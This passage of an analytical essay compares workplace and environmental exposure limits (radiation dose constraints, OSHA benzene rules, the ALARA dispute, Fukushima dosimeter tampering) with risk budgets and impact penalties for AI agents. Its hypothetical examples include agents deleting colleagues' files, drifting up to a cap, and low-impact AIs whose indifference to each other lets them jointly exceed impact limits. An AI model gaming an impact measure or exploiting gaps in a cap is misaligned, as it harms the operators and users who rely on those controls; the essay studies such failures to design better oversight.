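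Critics of this default argue that substances with unrelated mechanisms add nothing to a mixture's toxicity as long as each is below its threshold. The argument is sound if both conditions hold, but Backhaus and colleagues reply that official limits are not proven thresholds and that cells and organs interact too much for the substances' mechanisms to be fully independent.

Most limits include a safety margin, so a sum above 1 means that the margin has shrunk, not that anybody is ill. The size of the excess matters, though. One study of chemicals linked to declining sperm quality found combined exposures 5 to 100 times the acceptable total, and some came close to levels that harm animals.

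### Europe's proposed mixture factor

REACH, the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals, mostly regulates substances one at a time. A manufacturer has to keep a substance's risk quotient (exposure divided by the safe level) at or below 1. But manufacturers rarely know what else people are exposed to, and regulators lack the staff to assess every combination.

Backhaus and colleagues want to give each chemical a fixed maximum share instead. With a mixture allocation factor of $M$, no chemical's risk quotient may exceed $1/M$. Suppose people are exposed to five chemicals with quotients of 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Each is below 1, but the total is 1.3. A factor of 5 would cut the first two to 0.2, for a total of 0.6. A factor of 2.5 would be enough, since it would bring the total to exactly 1. But with twelve chemicals at 0.2 each, the total would remain 2.4 even with a factor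 of 5.

The right factor therefore depends on how many chemicals take up a large share, which varies from place to place. Proposals range from 5 to 100, and Backhaus and colleagues suggest starting at 5 and revising it as data come in. Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, opposes a blanket factor. Its *Action 6 Avoid integrating MAF in REACH* (2025) warns that makers of paints, fertilizers and adhesives would have to reformulate products or do their own safety assessments. Those costs are real, but a factor of 5 would not affect any chemical whose quotient is already below 0.2.

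The factor is not part of EU law, and its prospects have worsened. On April 27, 2026, a European Parliament committee announced that the Commission would not propose a full revision of REACH (Lorusso, 2026, *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*). The Commission could still add the factor through technical changes to the law's annexes. Its environment department publicized the proposal in August, but no major changes to REACH are expected in the near future (European Commission, 2026, *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures*).

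### Three ways to divide a total

Radiation protection uses dose constraints, which cap what one source may contribute. ICRP limits the total dose a member of the public may receive from planned activities to 1 mSv a year, but recommends that a radioactive waste site contribute no more than about 0.3 mSv. Someone living near three such sites could receive up to 0.9 mSv, which is within the limit, but a fourth site would raise the maximum to 1.2 mSv. With this method, regulators don't have to track each person's total dose. It works because hardly anyone lives near four large sources.

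American water law starts from the total. When a lake or river is too polluted, the state calculates a total maximum daily load, the most of a pollutant that the water can receive and still meet its quality standard:

$$\text{TMDL} = \sum \text{WLA} + \sum \text{LA} + \text{MOS}.$$

The wasteload allocations (WLA) go to point sources such as sewage pipes. The load allocations (LA) cover natural background and diffuse sources such as farm runoff. The margin of safety (MOS) allows for errors in the calculation.

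Suppose a lake can take 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day. The state might allot a combined 40 to two sewage plants and 50 to runoff and natural sources, and keep 10 as the margin of safety. The plants need permits that reflect their shares, but federal law requires no such permit for most farm runoff. If runoff and natural sources actually add 65, the lake receives 105 kilograms even though both plants obey their permits.

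The US pesticide "risk cup" represents the total exposure that EPA considers safe. Every approved use of a pesticide fills part of the cup, whether people are exposed through food, drinking water or products in the home. Pesticides that harm the body by the same mechanism share a cup. Once it is full, EPA cannot approve another use unless exposure from an existing one falls. A manufacturer may therefore give up a pesticide's use on a minor crop to keep room for its use on a profitable one.

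These methods treat newcomers very differently:

| Method | Who divides the total | What a newcomer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Dose constraint | Regulators for the public, usually employers for workers | A cap of its own, even if others are nearby |
| Total maximum daily load | The state, with EPA's approval | Part of a reserve, or room freed by cuts elsewhere |
| Risk cup | EPA, as it approves each use | Whatever room is left |
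| Proposed EU mixture factor | EU lawmakers, with one rule for many chemicals | The same maximum share as existing chemicals |

A fixed cap per source is easy to enforce because nobody has to know the total, but it fails when there are too many sources. A shared limit on the total solves that problem, but whoever arrived first may hold most of the allowance. A fixed cap per agent would be a particularly weak control for AI agents, because their number can double in an afternoon.

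### Tiny doses to a hundred million people

Dose constraints protect individuals, while collective dose is the sum of the doses received by everyone in a group, measured in person-sieverts. *Mortality and cancer incidence following occupational radiation exposure* (Muirhead, O'Hagan and colleagues, 2009) reports a collective dose of 4,348 person-sieverts for 174,541 British radiation workers, an average of 24.9 mSv each over their working lives. The 6% of workers with at least 100 mSv accounted for 59% of the total, so the average is a poor guide to who bore the risk.

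Now suppose that 100 million people each receive 0.01 mSv, a small fraction of a year's natural background. The collective dose is

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00001\ \text{Sv} = 1{,}000\ \text{person-sieverts}.$$

At ICRP's estimate of about 5% harm per sievert, this comes to 50 deaths if all of the harm is fatal. Each person's added risk is 1 in 2 million. About 20 million of these people would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone makes that number vary by about 4,000, so no study could detect the extra 50.

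ICRP warns against using collective dose to predict deaths in this way. The calculation assumes that the linear model holds at 0.01 mSv, where there is no direct evidence, and multiplying by a huge population makes the result look like a count of actual deaths. Ten thousand workers with 100 mSv each would also have a collective dose of 1,000 person-sieverts, but the estimate of 50 deaths would then rest on data from people with similar doses. ICRP recommends collective dose mainly for comparing options, such as two ways of shielding workers on the same job.

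The same caution applies to AI, but only when someone has extrapolated the risk. If an agent makes an unauthorized change in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary runs, then 100 million similar runs will produce about 10,000 such changes. That forecast is legitimate because it applies a measured rate to the same conditions. But suppose a study found harm among people who talk to a chatbot for five hours a day. Dividing that risk by 300 and applying it to 100 million people who use the chatbot for one minute a day would repeat the mistake that ICRP warns about. One minute of use might do a small harm that adds up to something serious across so many people, or it might do no harm at all.

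### When each AI has a low impact

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) tried to make even a very powerful AI safe by penalizing its impact, measured against a world in which nobody ever switched it on. They saw that a series of such AIs might together have a large impact even if no single one did.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose to fix this by making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce. Such an AI would have no reason to leave half a plan for another to complete. They call this remedy "a patch for a particular issue" and do not claim that it solves the general problem.

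They also use indifference deliberately in the same paper, to achieve a large joint effect. In their example, a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI, Alice, calculates the horizontal coordinate for aiming the laser, and another, Bob, calculates the vertical one. Each cares only about the case in which the other is switched off. In that case the laser would miss, so each can give its coordinate and still count as having a low impact. In reality both are on, and the laser hits the asteroid. The method would fail if Alice and Bob were robots that could see each other, because they would have to invent explanations for what they saw.

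People want the joint effect here, but the same arithmetic applies when the joint effect is harmful. Suppose that 1,000 AI agents each manage one customer's savings at the same bank, which has enough cash for 600 withdrawals. A rumour spreads, all 1,000 agents withdraw the money, and the bank fails. Each agent would still measure its own impact as close to zero. Its single withdrawal is harmless if it assumes the others are switched off, and makes no difference if it takes them into account, because the other 999 withdrawals would have ruined the bank anyway.

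Comparing the world with all 1,000 agents to the world with none of them reveals the damage. A shared budget therefore needs a shared baseline, and measuring each agent separately, however carefully, is not a substitute.

### An additive budget in CENTRY

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide a risk budget among the parts of one AI system. They define risk $R$ as the expected harm over a stated period, and split it into risk from the datasets, the hardware and the model:

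$$R \approx R^{(D)} + R^{(H)} + R^{(M)}.$$

Each part has its own budget, and the three budgets add up to the total $B$. CENTRY cannot observe these risks directly, so it monitors what the system does and infers which part is probably responsible for unusual behaviour. In a made-up example, a normally cautious medical assistant gives a confident answer about two drugs without citing a source. CENTRY traces this to an unreliable reference source, disables it, and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may answer confidently.

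Adding the risks from each part of a system is harder to justify than adding badge readings. Suppose a reference database is wrong in 2% of cases and the model misses half of those errors, so 1% of answers are wrong. A perfect database would prevent all the wrong answers, and so would a perfect model. If we attribute to each part the errors that fixing it would prevent, the total is 2%, twice the actual risk. We can divide the 1% between the database and the model only by convention.

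Banerjee and Raju acknowledge this, and present the split as a working approximation that does not assume the parts are independent. They prove that if every part stays within its budget and interactions add at most $\varepsilon$ to the total, the system's total risk is at most $B + \varepsilon$. This bound is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is small. They have not yet tested CENTRY on a real system, and they leave interactions among several AI systems to future work.

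The probabilities would also be hard to verify. Suppose we want to be 95% sure that all three parts stay within budget for 100 time steps, and we divide the allowed 5% chance of failure equally among the parts and steps. Each part's chance of exceeding its budget at any step then has to be below 1 in 6,000 ($0.05/300$). Showing this directly for one part would take about 18,000 independent steps without a failure.

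CENTRY's budgets might still help an operator find which part of a system to fix. But as a cap on total harm, even perfectly estimated budgets would leave room for rare catastrophes, as does training an agent to stay within an average.

### A thousand copies with the same fault

A company runs 1,000 agents, and each day every agent has a 1% chance of wrongly deleting one customer's file. The expected total is 10 deletions a day. If the agents fail for unrelated reasons, the actual total will nearly always be close to 10. But if they are copies of one model and share a fault, all of them may fail on the same day.

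The table compares three cases. In the middle one, a shared fault affects all the agents on 0.5% of days, and separate faults account for the rest of each agent's 1% risk.

| | Separate faults | Partly shared | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deletions per day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 70 | 99 |
| Chance of more than 30 in a day | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
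| Chance of a day with none | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 155 | 99 in 100 |

A budget that limits only expected harm treats all three cases alike. A limit of 30 deletions a day would distinguish separate faults, which would practically never exceed it, from a shared fault, which would exceed it about every three months.

Even a weak connection between failures matters in a large group. If $n$ agents each fail with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two agents' failures is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the total is

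$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)}.$$

With 1,000 agents, a correlation of only 0.01 raises it from about 3 to 10. Radiation protection can mostly ignore this problem because one radiographer's cancer does not make a colleague's more likely.

The shared fault is also the hardest to notice in advance. If all of a company's agents share it, the company has a 55% chance of seeing no deletions for 60 days, and its managers may well conclude that the agents are safe. With separate faults, they would have seen about 600 deletions by then and probably fixed something.

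Giving each agent a fixed share of the budget does not work here. Thirty deletions divided among 1,000 agents is 0.03 each, so no agent could delete anything. A shared counter, like Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's for purchasing agents, avoids this problem if each agent reserves its deletions before making them. Otherwise 1,000 agents could check the counter in the same second, see that deletions remain, and all go ahead.

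The company can also release a new version to 20 agents first. If each agent deletes at most one file, a fault in that version causes at most 20 deletions on the first day. This does little against an old fault that only a particular event triggers, such as a price alert or a rumour about a bank. Using models from several developers might limit the damage from such a fault, but only if the models don't share it.

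### Who could hold a shared budget

The company that deploys the agents is the natural holder of a budget for changes to its own files and accounts. It controls their permissions, and it can count every agent's actions together, whichever developer made the model. Its position is similar to that of a radiographer's employer. It also has a reason to keep the count honest, since most of the damage falls on its own systems. (An agent that gets a fresh allowance under a new name would defeat this count.)

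A developer can see the same model failing in many companies at once, which no single customer can. Developers are therefore in the best position to limit how many copies of an untested version run at the same time, and to withdraw a version when a shared fault appears. But they would be poorly suited to holding the whole budget, because they often can't tell what an action did to a customer's business, they don't see their rivals' models, and a strict budget would reduce their own sales.

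A user's time with chatbots is spread across services, and only the user is present for all of it. California's coming limit of two hours a day for minors applies to each operator, so a teenager using companion apps from three operators could apparently spend six hours a day on them. This resembles a dose constraint without an overall limit. A parental control on the teenager's phone could add up the time across apps without sharing the conversations, but it would miss use on a friend's device. Users can't manage budgets for harm to other people, because they rarely see that harm and may benefit from what causes it.

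Harms such as the bank's failure fall on people outside any one company, so limiting them requires a regulator or a similar body that can see across companies. A bank supervisor could require firms whose agents manage savings to report how much money the agents might move within an hour, and could limit the total. The supervisor would face the same choice as a state that divides a lake's pollution limit among polluters. Shares based on past use would favour the largest firms, while equal shares would reward a firm for splitting itself in two. Keeping part of the total in reserve for newcomers seems sensible, and so does a margin of safety, because some agents will belong to firms the supervisor doesn't know about.

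## Choosing the number, and reducing exposure below it

A supervisor who has worked out how to divide a total among banks still has to decide how large the total should be. This requires judging how much risk is too much, even with a perfect dose-response curve.

### The benzene case

Benzene, a component of petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. It had little evidence about harm at 10 ppm, but its policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen was safe and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. Oil companies sued, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four.

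Justice Stevens's lead opinion held that OSHA must first show that the existing exposure poses a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene significant. These risks differ by a factor of a million. Although Stevens wrote that the test was not a "mathematical straitjacket", OSHA has used one in a thousand as its benchmark.

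Justice Marshall objected in dissent that scientists often cannot quantify a risk, and that the ruling put the burden of that uncertainty on workers.

The law tells OSHA to protect people exposed throughout their working lives, which the agency takes to mean 45 years. If a year at one unit of exposure adds a risk $r$, and risk is proportional to total exposure, then the level that produces a lifetime risk $p$ is

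$$L = \frac{p}{45\,r}.$$

When OSHA revised its benzene limit in 1987, it estimated that 45 years at 10 ppm would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and 45 years at 1 ppm would cause 10. With $p$ at one in a thousand, the formula gives a limit of about 0.1 ppm. OSHA chose 1 ppm, which it considered the lowest feasible level, and so accepted ten times the benchmark risk.

In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress wanted OSHA to reduce exposure as far as feasible, without weighing the costs against the benefits. OSHA considers cost only to judge what an industry can bear. In practice, OSHA uses the one-in-a-thousand benchmark to decide whether it may act, then often sets the limit at the lowest level it considers feasible. Its 2006 limit for hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer, leaves an estimated 10 to 45 deaths per 1,000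 workers over 45 years.

Few people spend 45 years in the same exposed job. Someone who leaves after five years has about a ninth of the calculated risk, so assuming 45 years of exposure is very cautious for most workers and about right for the few who stay.

### What the radiation limits permit

The same calculation works for radiation. Someone who receives 20 mSv a year, the average that ICRP allows, accumulates 900 mSv in 45 years. ICRP's cancer estimate for adults is 4.1% per sievert, slightly below its figure for the whole population because children are more sensitive. The nominal risk is therefore

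$$0.9\ \text{Sv} \times 4.1\%\ \text{per Sv} \approx 3.7\%,$$

or 37 in 1,000.

| Dose every year for 45 years | Total | Nominal cancer risk per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 mSv (average at one Chongqing hospital in 2025) | 17 mSv | 0.7 |
| 0.54 mSv | 24 mSv | 1 |
| 20 mSv (ICRP's limit) | 900 mSv | 37 |
| 50 mSv (the American limit) | 2,250 mSv | 92 |

A radiation limit that met OSHA's benchmark for chemicals would be about half a millisievert a year, which is lower than the limit for the public. The average hospital worker in Chongqing already receives less than that.

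The true risk at the American limit may be higher than the last row suggests. David Richardson, who led the INWORKS study of nuclear workers, puts it at about 20% (quoted in Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). ICRP's estimate halves the risk found at high doses, but the INWORKS results provide little support for doing so. Richardson says 20% is far above the risk regulators usually accept for carcinogens at work. In its guidance, NIOSH aims for no more than one extra cancer per 10,000 workers.

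When ICRP adopted its limit of 20 mSv a year in 1990, it called doses above the limit unacceptable and doses just below it tolerable rather than safe. It estimated that a worker who received 20 mSv every year would have a 3.6% chance of eventually dying from the radiation.

The American limit has a different rationale. According to the NRC, the 1991 rules were meant to make a radiation worker's risk of fatal cancer roughly equal to the risk of death in industries without radiation. The two risks are similar for typical workers, since a dose of 1 mSv carries a nominal risk of about 4 in 100,000, and fatal injuries killed about 3.5 in 100,000 American workers in 2023. But a dose of 50 mSv carries about fifty times the risk of 1 mSv, so the two are no longer similar for anyone near the limit.

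When the NRC announced its proposal in July 2026, it described the limits as "set well below levels associated with known health effects" (NRC, 2026). They are well below the doses that cause burns, but the description is hard to reconcile with the evidence on cancer. INWORKS found a significant excess of fatal cancers even when the analysis was restricted to total doses up to 50 mGy, which a worker at the American limit could receive in a year.

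### A price on each unit of dose

ALARA requires employers to keep reducing doses below the limit for as long as the reduction is reasonable. Without it, an employer who could easily cut a worker's dose from 15 mSv to 5 would not have to, because 15 is already below the limit.

One way to define "reasonable" is to give each unit of dose a price. If $X$ is the cost of protection, $S$ the collective dose that remains and $\alpha$ the price per unit of dose, the employer should choose the protection that minimizes

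$$X + \alpha S.$$

The proposed American rule gives $5,200 per person-rem, or $520 per person-millisievert, as an example of a reasonable cost, according to the American Institute of Physics. At 5% harm per sievert, that works out to about $10 million per death.

Suppose a repair job would give a team a collective dose of 100 person-mSv. The employer can add three kinds of protection, one after another:

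| Protection | Total spent | Dose remaining (person-mSv) | Cost of the last step per person-mSv avoided | $X + \alpha S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 100 | – | $52,000 |
| Lead shield | $10,000 | 60 | $250 | $41,200 |
| Shield and long-handled tools | $25,000 | 30 | $500 | $40,600 |
| Shield, tools and a robot | $65,000 | 10 | $2,000 | $70,200 |

The employer should buy the shield and the tools, but not the robot. An employer who ignores the price and buys every available protection will spend another $40,000 to avoid 20 person-mSv, which carries a nominal risk of one death per thousand such jobs.

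The price is the same no matter who receives the dose. If one very experienced technician could do the whole job alone and receive 60 mSv, the formula would rank that above ten people receiving 10 mSv each, because the total dose is lower. The individual limit rules it out, which is a good reason to have both a price and a limit.

### The American dispute over ALARA

Executive Order 14300, the May 2025 order on the linear model, also directed NRC to reconsider ALARA and consider fixed limits instead. AIP quotes the order's criticism that current rules make nuclear plants protect people against radiation "below naturally occurring levels". Comparing a dose with natural radiation can show that the dose is small, but not that adding it is harmless, because under the linear model natural radiation causes cancer too.

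The Energy Department moved first. Camacho (2026) reported in *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had initialed a memo on January 9 to drop ALARA, partly to help companies in the department's reactor pilot programs. A week later a spokesperson denied it, saying that "as of now" the department had not removed or modified its ALARA standards (ExchangeMonitor, *DOE denies ditching ALARA*, 2026). Both accounts may be accurate, since a memo can order changes that take months to carry out. According to McDermott, the department had stopped using ALARA by July.

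NRC's proposal followed on July 1. In 2021 the agency still defended ALARA, saying it required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. NRC now argues that practice has drifted from that standard. Employers can't tell when they have done enough, and inspectors can enforce such a vague duty selectively or inconsistently. Companies vary widely in what they will pay to avoid a unit of dose, and most pay far more than NRC's own figure. Ho Nieh, the agency's chairman, objects in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* to "an open-ended expectation that exposure should always be reduced further".

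Some specialists outside the agency agree about the practice. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that people drove doses as low as possible and "the 'reasonable' part got lost". Pushing doses down can also cause other injuries. Kathryn Higley, president of the American advisory council on radiation protection, gave McDermott the example of a worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing because of a little radioactive dust in the air. The worker moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could do more harm than the dust.

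The replacement is a "graded approach", in which employers must add protection as doses pass set levels. Training, monitoring and warning signs come first, and shielding or more careful planning may follow as doses approach the limit. Pappas explains that operators would not have to reduce doses to the public below 0.25 mSv a year. For doses between 0.25 and 1 mSv, they could use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to make reductions, and doses above 1 mSv would remain illegal.

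This gives operators the stopping point they lacked. The reason for stopping at 0.25 mSv is less clear. The NRC still holds that risk is proportional to dose, which implies that 0.1 mSv to each of ten people does as much harm as 1 mSv to one. The cost of paperwork could justify stopping there when few people are exposed. At $520 per millisievert, removing one neighbour's entire 0.25 mSv is worth $130 a year, less than the cost of analysing how to do it. If a thousand neighbours each received that dose, removing it would be worth $130,000 a year.

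Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, wants NRC to improve ALARA instead of abolishing it. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, told McDermott that she had expected the agency to clarify what "reasonable" meant. NRC considered a clarification but decided it would not solve the problem permanently. Its reasons seem weak. If employers overspend because they don't know when to stop, a binding price per unit of dose would give them a stopping point, and inspectors could apply it equally to everyone.

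### Whether doses would rise

The main fear is that doses will drift up toward the limit. UCS's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) argues that companies may save money by skimping on shielding. The NRC replies that working in areas with more radiation is slow and expensive, because employers have to restrict access and do more surveys. The industry's trade association also promises to keep doses low.

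This is fairly convincing for workers. Employers already have the shielding, the habits and the trained staff, and high doses still cost them money. A large drift seems less likely in existing plants than in new ones, whose designers will decide how much shielding to build in.

Plants have less incentive to reduce the public's exposure, because they save nothing by keeping their neighbours' doses low. Pappas reports that plants now aim to keep the dose from radioactive wastewater to 0.03 mSv a year or less, but under the proposal would have to act only at 0.25 mSv. Someone who received 0.25 mSv a year for 70 years would have a nominal risk of about 9 in 10,000. NRC expects real doses to be far lower, since its calculation uses a hypothetical person living at the edge of the site.

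The proposal also weakens an old argument for the 50 mSv limit. NRC once decided that adopting ICRP's 20 mSv limit was not worth the cost because workers were already receiving less than that, but they were working under ALARA at the time. Higley told McDermott that the United States may need to align its limit with other countries' if ALARA goes. That seems right, because the lower limit would cost little if doses stayed at their current level and would matter a great deal for workers' protection if doses rose.

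A small rise in exposure would cancel the proposal's benefits, by the NRC's own figures. Its draft analysis estimates that the whole package would save industry, state regulators and the agency about $10.5 million a year. At $520 per person-millisievert, an extra 20 person-sieverts a year would offset those savings. If the rule affected 100,000 workers, that would be an average of 0.2 mSv each. The savings are also tiny for an industry in which one plant can cost over $30 billion, so the proposal is unlikely to bring many new reactors.

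No final rule seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The last date in the NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), is November 23, apparently the target for the final rule. But the proposal, which the same schedule listed for April, came out in July. The agency must also respond to all significant comments before it can finish the rule (ANS, *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*).

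### An impact penalty is a price

An impact penalty does for an AI system what a price per millisievert does for an employer. In Armstrong and Levinstein's notation, the AI maximizes

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is the value of the task, $R$ is the AI's impact on the world and $\mu$ is the price of a unit of impact.

The NRC could calculate its price from the value of a life and the risk per unit of dose. Nobody has comparable figures for $R$, so a developer would have to find $\mu$ by trial and error. The obvious method is to start with $\mu$ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might instead go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

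For example, an agent has to free up disk space, and $u$ is the number of gigabytes it frees. It can do nothing, delete temporary files, or delete old project folders that colleagues may still want.

| Option | $u$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Delete temporary files | 5 | 2 |
| Delete project folders | 20 | 6 |

If $\mu$ is above 3.33, both kinds of deletion have a negative score and the agent does nothing. If $\mu$ is just below 3.33, deleting the project folders scores slightly above zero and deleting the temporary files scores about −1.7, so the agent deletes the folders. No value of $\mu$ makes it choose the temporary files, because the folders give more space per unit of impact. Capping $R$ at 5 does make it choose the temporary files.

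The penalty works when drastic actions bring smaller returns. If the folders held only 8 gigabytes, any $\mu$ between 0.75 and 2.5 would lead the agent to delete just the temporary files. A developer often can't know which situation an agent will face, and an agent clever enough to find new options may find one with a very high return.

A cap alone gives the agent no reason to reduce its impact below the cap. Suppose the agent can also delete the temporary files together with a colleague's saved search results, which frees 5.1 gigabytes with an impact of 5. Under a cap of 5, it will delete both, because the extra tenth of a gigabyte raises its score and the extra impact doesn't lower it. ALARA's defenders fear the same drift toward the limit, but the agent has no old habits or survey costs to hold it back. Adding even a small penalty for each unit of impact fixes this. With $\mu = 0.1$, deleting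 only the temporary files scores 4.8 and deleting both scores 4.6.

Neither method helps with harm that $R$ leaves out. If $R$ measured only the number of files and the project folders held a few very large ones, both the penalty and the cap could let the agent delete them.

### When a price beats a cap

*Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, works out when a regulator should charge for something harmful and when it should fix the amount. A factory that pays for each tonne of pollution will emit more when cleaning up is expensive, so the regulator sets the price without knowing the total. Fixing the amount makes the total known, but the factory may have to spend a great deal to meet it.

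The same reasoning applies to an operator who doesn't know how valuable an agent's work will be on a given day. Let $c$ be the rate at which the value of allowing one more side effect falls as their number grows, and let $b$ be the rate at which the harm from one more rises. The value also varies from day to day, with variance $\sigma^2$. The average advantage of a price over a cap is then

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2c^2}\,(c - b).$$

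A price is better than a cap only when $c$ is larger than $b$. Suppose the value of one more side effect falls by $2 with each one allowed and has a standard deviation of $8. If each side effect does $1 more harm than the one before, the price is better by $8 a day. If each does $4 more, the cap is better by $16 a day.

When every damaged file takes the same hour to restore, $b$ is zero, and it makes sense to accept more damage on days when the work is worth more. But when harm climbs steeply beyond some point, the total is what matters. The bank with enough cash for 600 withdrawals is an extreme case, because the 601st does far more damage than the 600th, and a price set slightly too low would let it happen.

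The simple version of Weitzman's formula assumes that the curves are straight lines and that the value of the work and the harm from it vary independently. The second assumption is often false for AI agents. The simulated purchasing agents had their best reason to buy just when the company could least afford it. A price per purchase would have let them buy most at that moment, which is a reason to prefer a cap.

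Minor internal changes, such as stray comments on support tickets, probably need only a penalty for each change. Payments and leaked passwords need a cap, since a single bad day can do lasting damage. Damage to files often needs both. If a team can restore 10 files a day, a sensible operator would penalize the agent for every damaged file and stop it when it reaches 10 in a day, before a backlog builds up.

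A penalty on side effects also works only to the extent that training or instructions make the agent respond to it, but a program outside the agent can enforce a cap.

### Where an AI budget's number could come from today

OSHA's formula uses an acceptable risk and an estimate of the harm per unit of exposure. A company can choose its own acceptable risk. Suppose it will accept an expected loss of $10,000 a month from messages that its agents wrongly send to outsiders, and each message costs an average of $200 in apologies and corrections. Its budget is then 50 such messages a month.

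The weak point of this calculation is the average cost of a wrong message, because rare but expensive errors can raise it sharply. If one wrong message in 10,000 reveals a trade secret worth $5 million, the average rises by $500 and the budget falls from 50 messages to 14. To be 95% confident that such leaks are rarer than one in 10,000, the company would need to see about 30,000 wrong messages without a leak. At 50 a month, this would take 50 years. A thousand similar companies that pooled their records could collect that many within a month.

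It is therefore realistic today to derive a budget from risk when losses can be measured in money and have a known maximum. The simulated purchasing agents meet this condition because their company capped each order and chose its acceptable daily loss in advance. Most changes to files and accounts don't yet, though better incident records could change that.

For slow changes in people, researchers have no reliable figure for the harm per hour of use, and nobody has decided what would correspond to one death in a thousand. People will reasonably disagree about whether a loss of a tenth of a standard deviation in sociability is acceptable for an assistant that saves someone five hours a week, and many would want to choose for themselves. California's two hours a day for minors is a judgement about this kind of trade-off.

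Otherwise an operator can start from the agent's normal rate of activity. Suppose a cleanup agent deletes an average of four unneeded workloads an hour, with ordinary random variation. A cap of 12 an hour would interrupt normal work by chance about once in five months of continuous operation, and would stop a runaway loop within seconds. Real work comes in bursts, so the cap might have to be higher, but a few weeks of logs would be enough to set it.

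Such a cap detects abnormal behaviour but does not measure acceptable harm. If one in ten of the agent's usual deletions is a mistake, a cap based on usual deletions permits those mistakes too. The cap can also rise gradually if an operator recalculates it every month from the latest logs, because each small increase in deletions raises it. It is better to keep the original reference period until a person decides to change it.

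Marshall's objection in the benzene case applies here. If operators waited until somebody had measured the harm per deletion or per conversation, the people affected would suffer any harm done in the meantime. A cap set well above normal use rarely restricts anyone, so an operator needs much less evidence to justify it than OSHA needed to make an entire industry rebuild its ventilation.

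## Monitoring, records and sources that can adapt

A limit restricts exposure only if someone measures the exposure and must act on the result. Workplaces rely on instruments, on duties that begin before exposure reaches the limit, and on records that outlast any one job.

### Badges and air pumps

A radiographer's badge gives an annual total of radiation dose, but the laboratory reads it only every few months. That is too slow for someone repairing a reactor, who could receive a year's permitted dose in an afternoon. These workers also carry an electronic dosimeter, which displays the dose so far and sounds an alarm at a preset level.

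For chemicals, the worker usually wears a small pump that draws air through a filter near the collar. At 2 litres a minute, it samples 0.96 cubic metres in an eight-hour shift. If a laboratory finds 0.78 milligrams of manganese on the filter, the average concentration was $0.78/0.96 \approx 0.81$ milligrams per cubic metre. A wall monitor would probably show less, because it is much farther from the fumes than a welder's face is.

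Measuring everyone is expensive. American rules require radiation monitoring only for workers likely to receive more than a tenth of the annual limit, so the system depends on the employer being right about who is exposed.

### Action levels

Employers often sample the air on a few days and infer exposure on the others. Suppose a worker's exposure is half the limit on a typical day, and between a quarter of the limit and the full limit on two-thirds of days. Exposure then exceeds the limit on about one day in six, and a single sample will probably miss those days.

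OSHA deals with the problem by setting action levels, which trigger duties before exposure reaches the limit. The limit for lead is 50 micrograms per cubic metre and the action level is 30. If the air reaches 30, the employer has to repeat the sampling at least every six months and provide blood tests for workers who are above that level on more than 30 days a year. The action level for noise is an average of 85 decibels over eight hours, which is half of OSHA's daily allowance. It triggers yearly hearing tests and free hearing protection.

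An AI budget could use the same device. If an operator tolerates 50 unrepaired files, a person could review the agent's recent work when the count reaches 25. That would leave time to find the cause before the agent had to stop.

### Records that follow a worker

Radiation workers often move between sites, and several European countries give them a passbook that records their doses. In the United States, an employer must find out what dose a monitored worker has already received that year. For each quarter in which the record is missing and the worker may have been exposed, the employer must subtract 12.5 mSv from the annual allowance of 50 mSv.

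This rule is clever because it treats a missing record as a used allowance. If missing records counted as zero exposure, a worker who wanted more shifts would have a reason to lose their records.

### Lead plates at Fukushima

Workers and employers can also falsify a dose reading before anyone records it. The *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper reported in July 2012 that an executive at Build-Up, a subcontractor at the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant, had told about ten workers in December 2011 to cover their dosimeters with lead plates. The executive had warned them that they would otherwise soon reach the limit of 50 mSv a year and have to stop working there.

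Three millimetres of lead stops roughly 30% of the gamma rays from caesium-137, one of the main contaminants at the plant. If a plate that thick lowered every reading by 30%, a worker with a recorded dose of 50 mSv would have received about 71 mSv.

The dosimeters worked, but the workers wearing them could lose their income if the readings were accurate. The plant's operator later introduced protective suits with a transparent chest panel so that others could see the dosimeter. This made cheating harder, but workers still had a financial reason to cheat. Medical removal for lead handles this better because workers keep their pay.

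### People who leave the data

Even accurate records can make an exposure seem safer than it is. People with jobs are healthier on average than people without them, and workers who fall ill are more likely to leave. Epidemiologists call the resulting bias the healthy-worker effect. In the British study by Muirhead and colleagues, radiation workers died of cancer at 84% of the general population's rate, although radiation did not protect them. Comparing workers with different doses, as the INWORKS study did, removes much of this bias.

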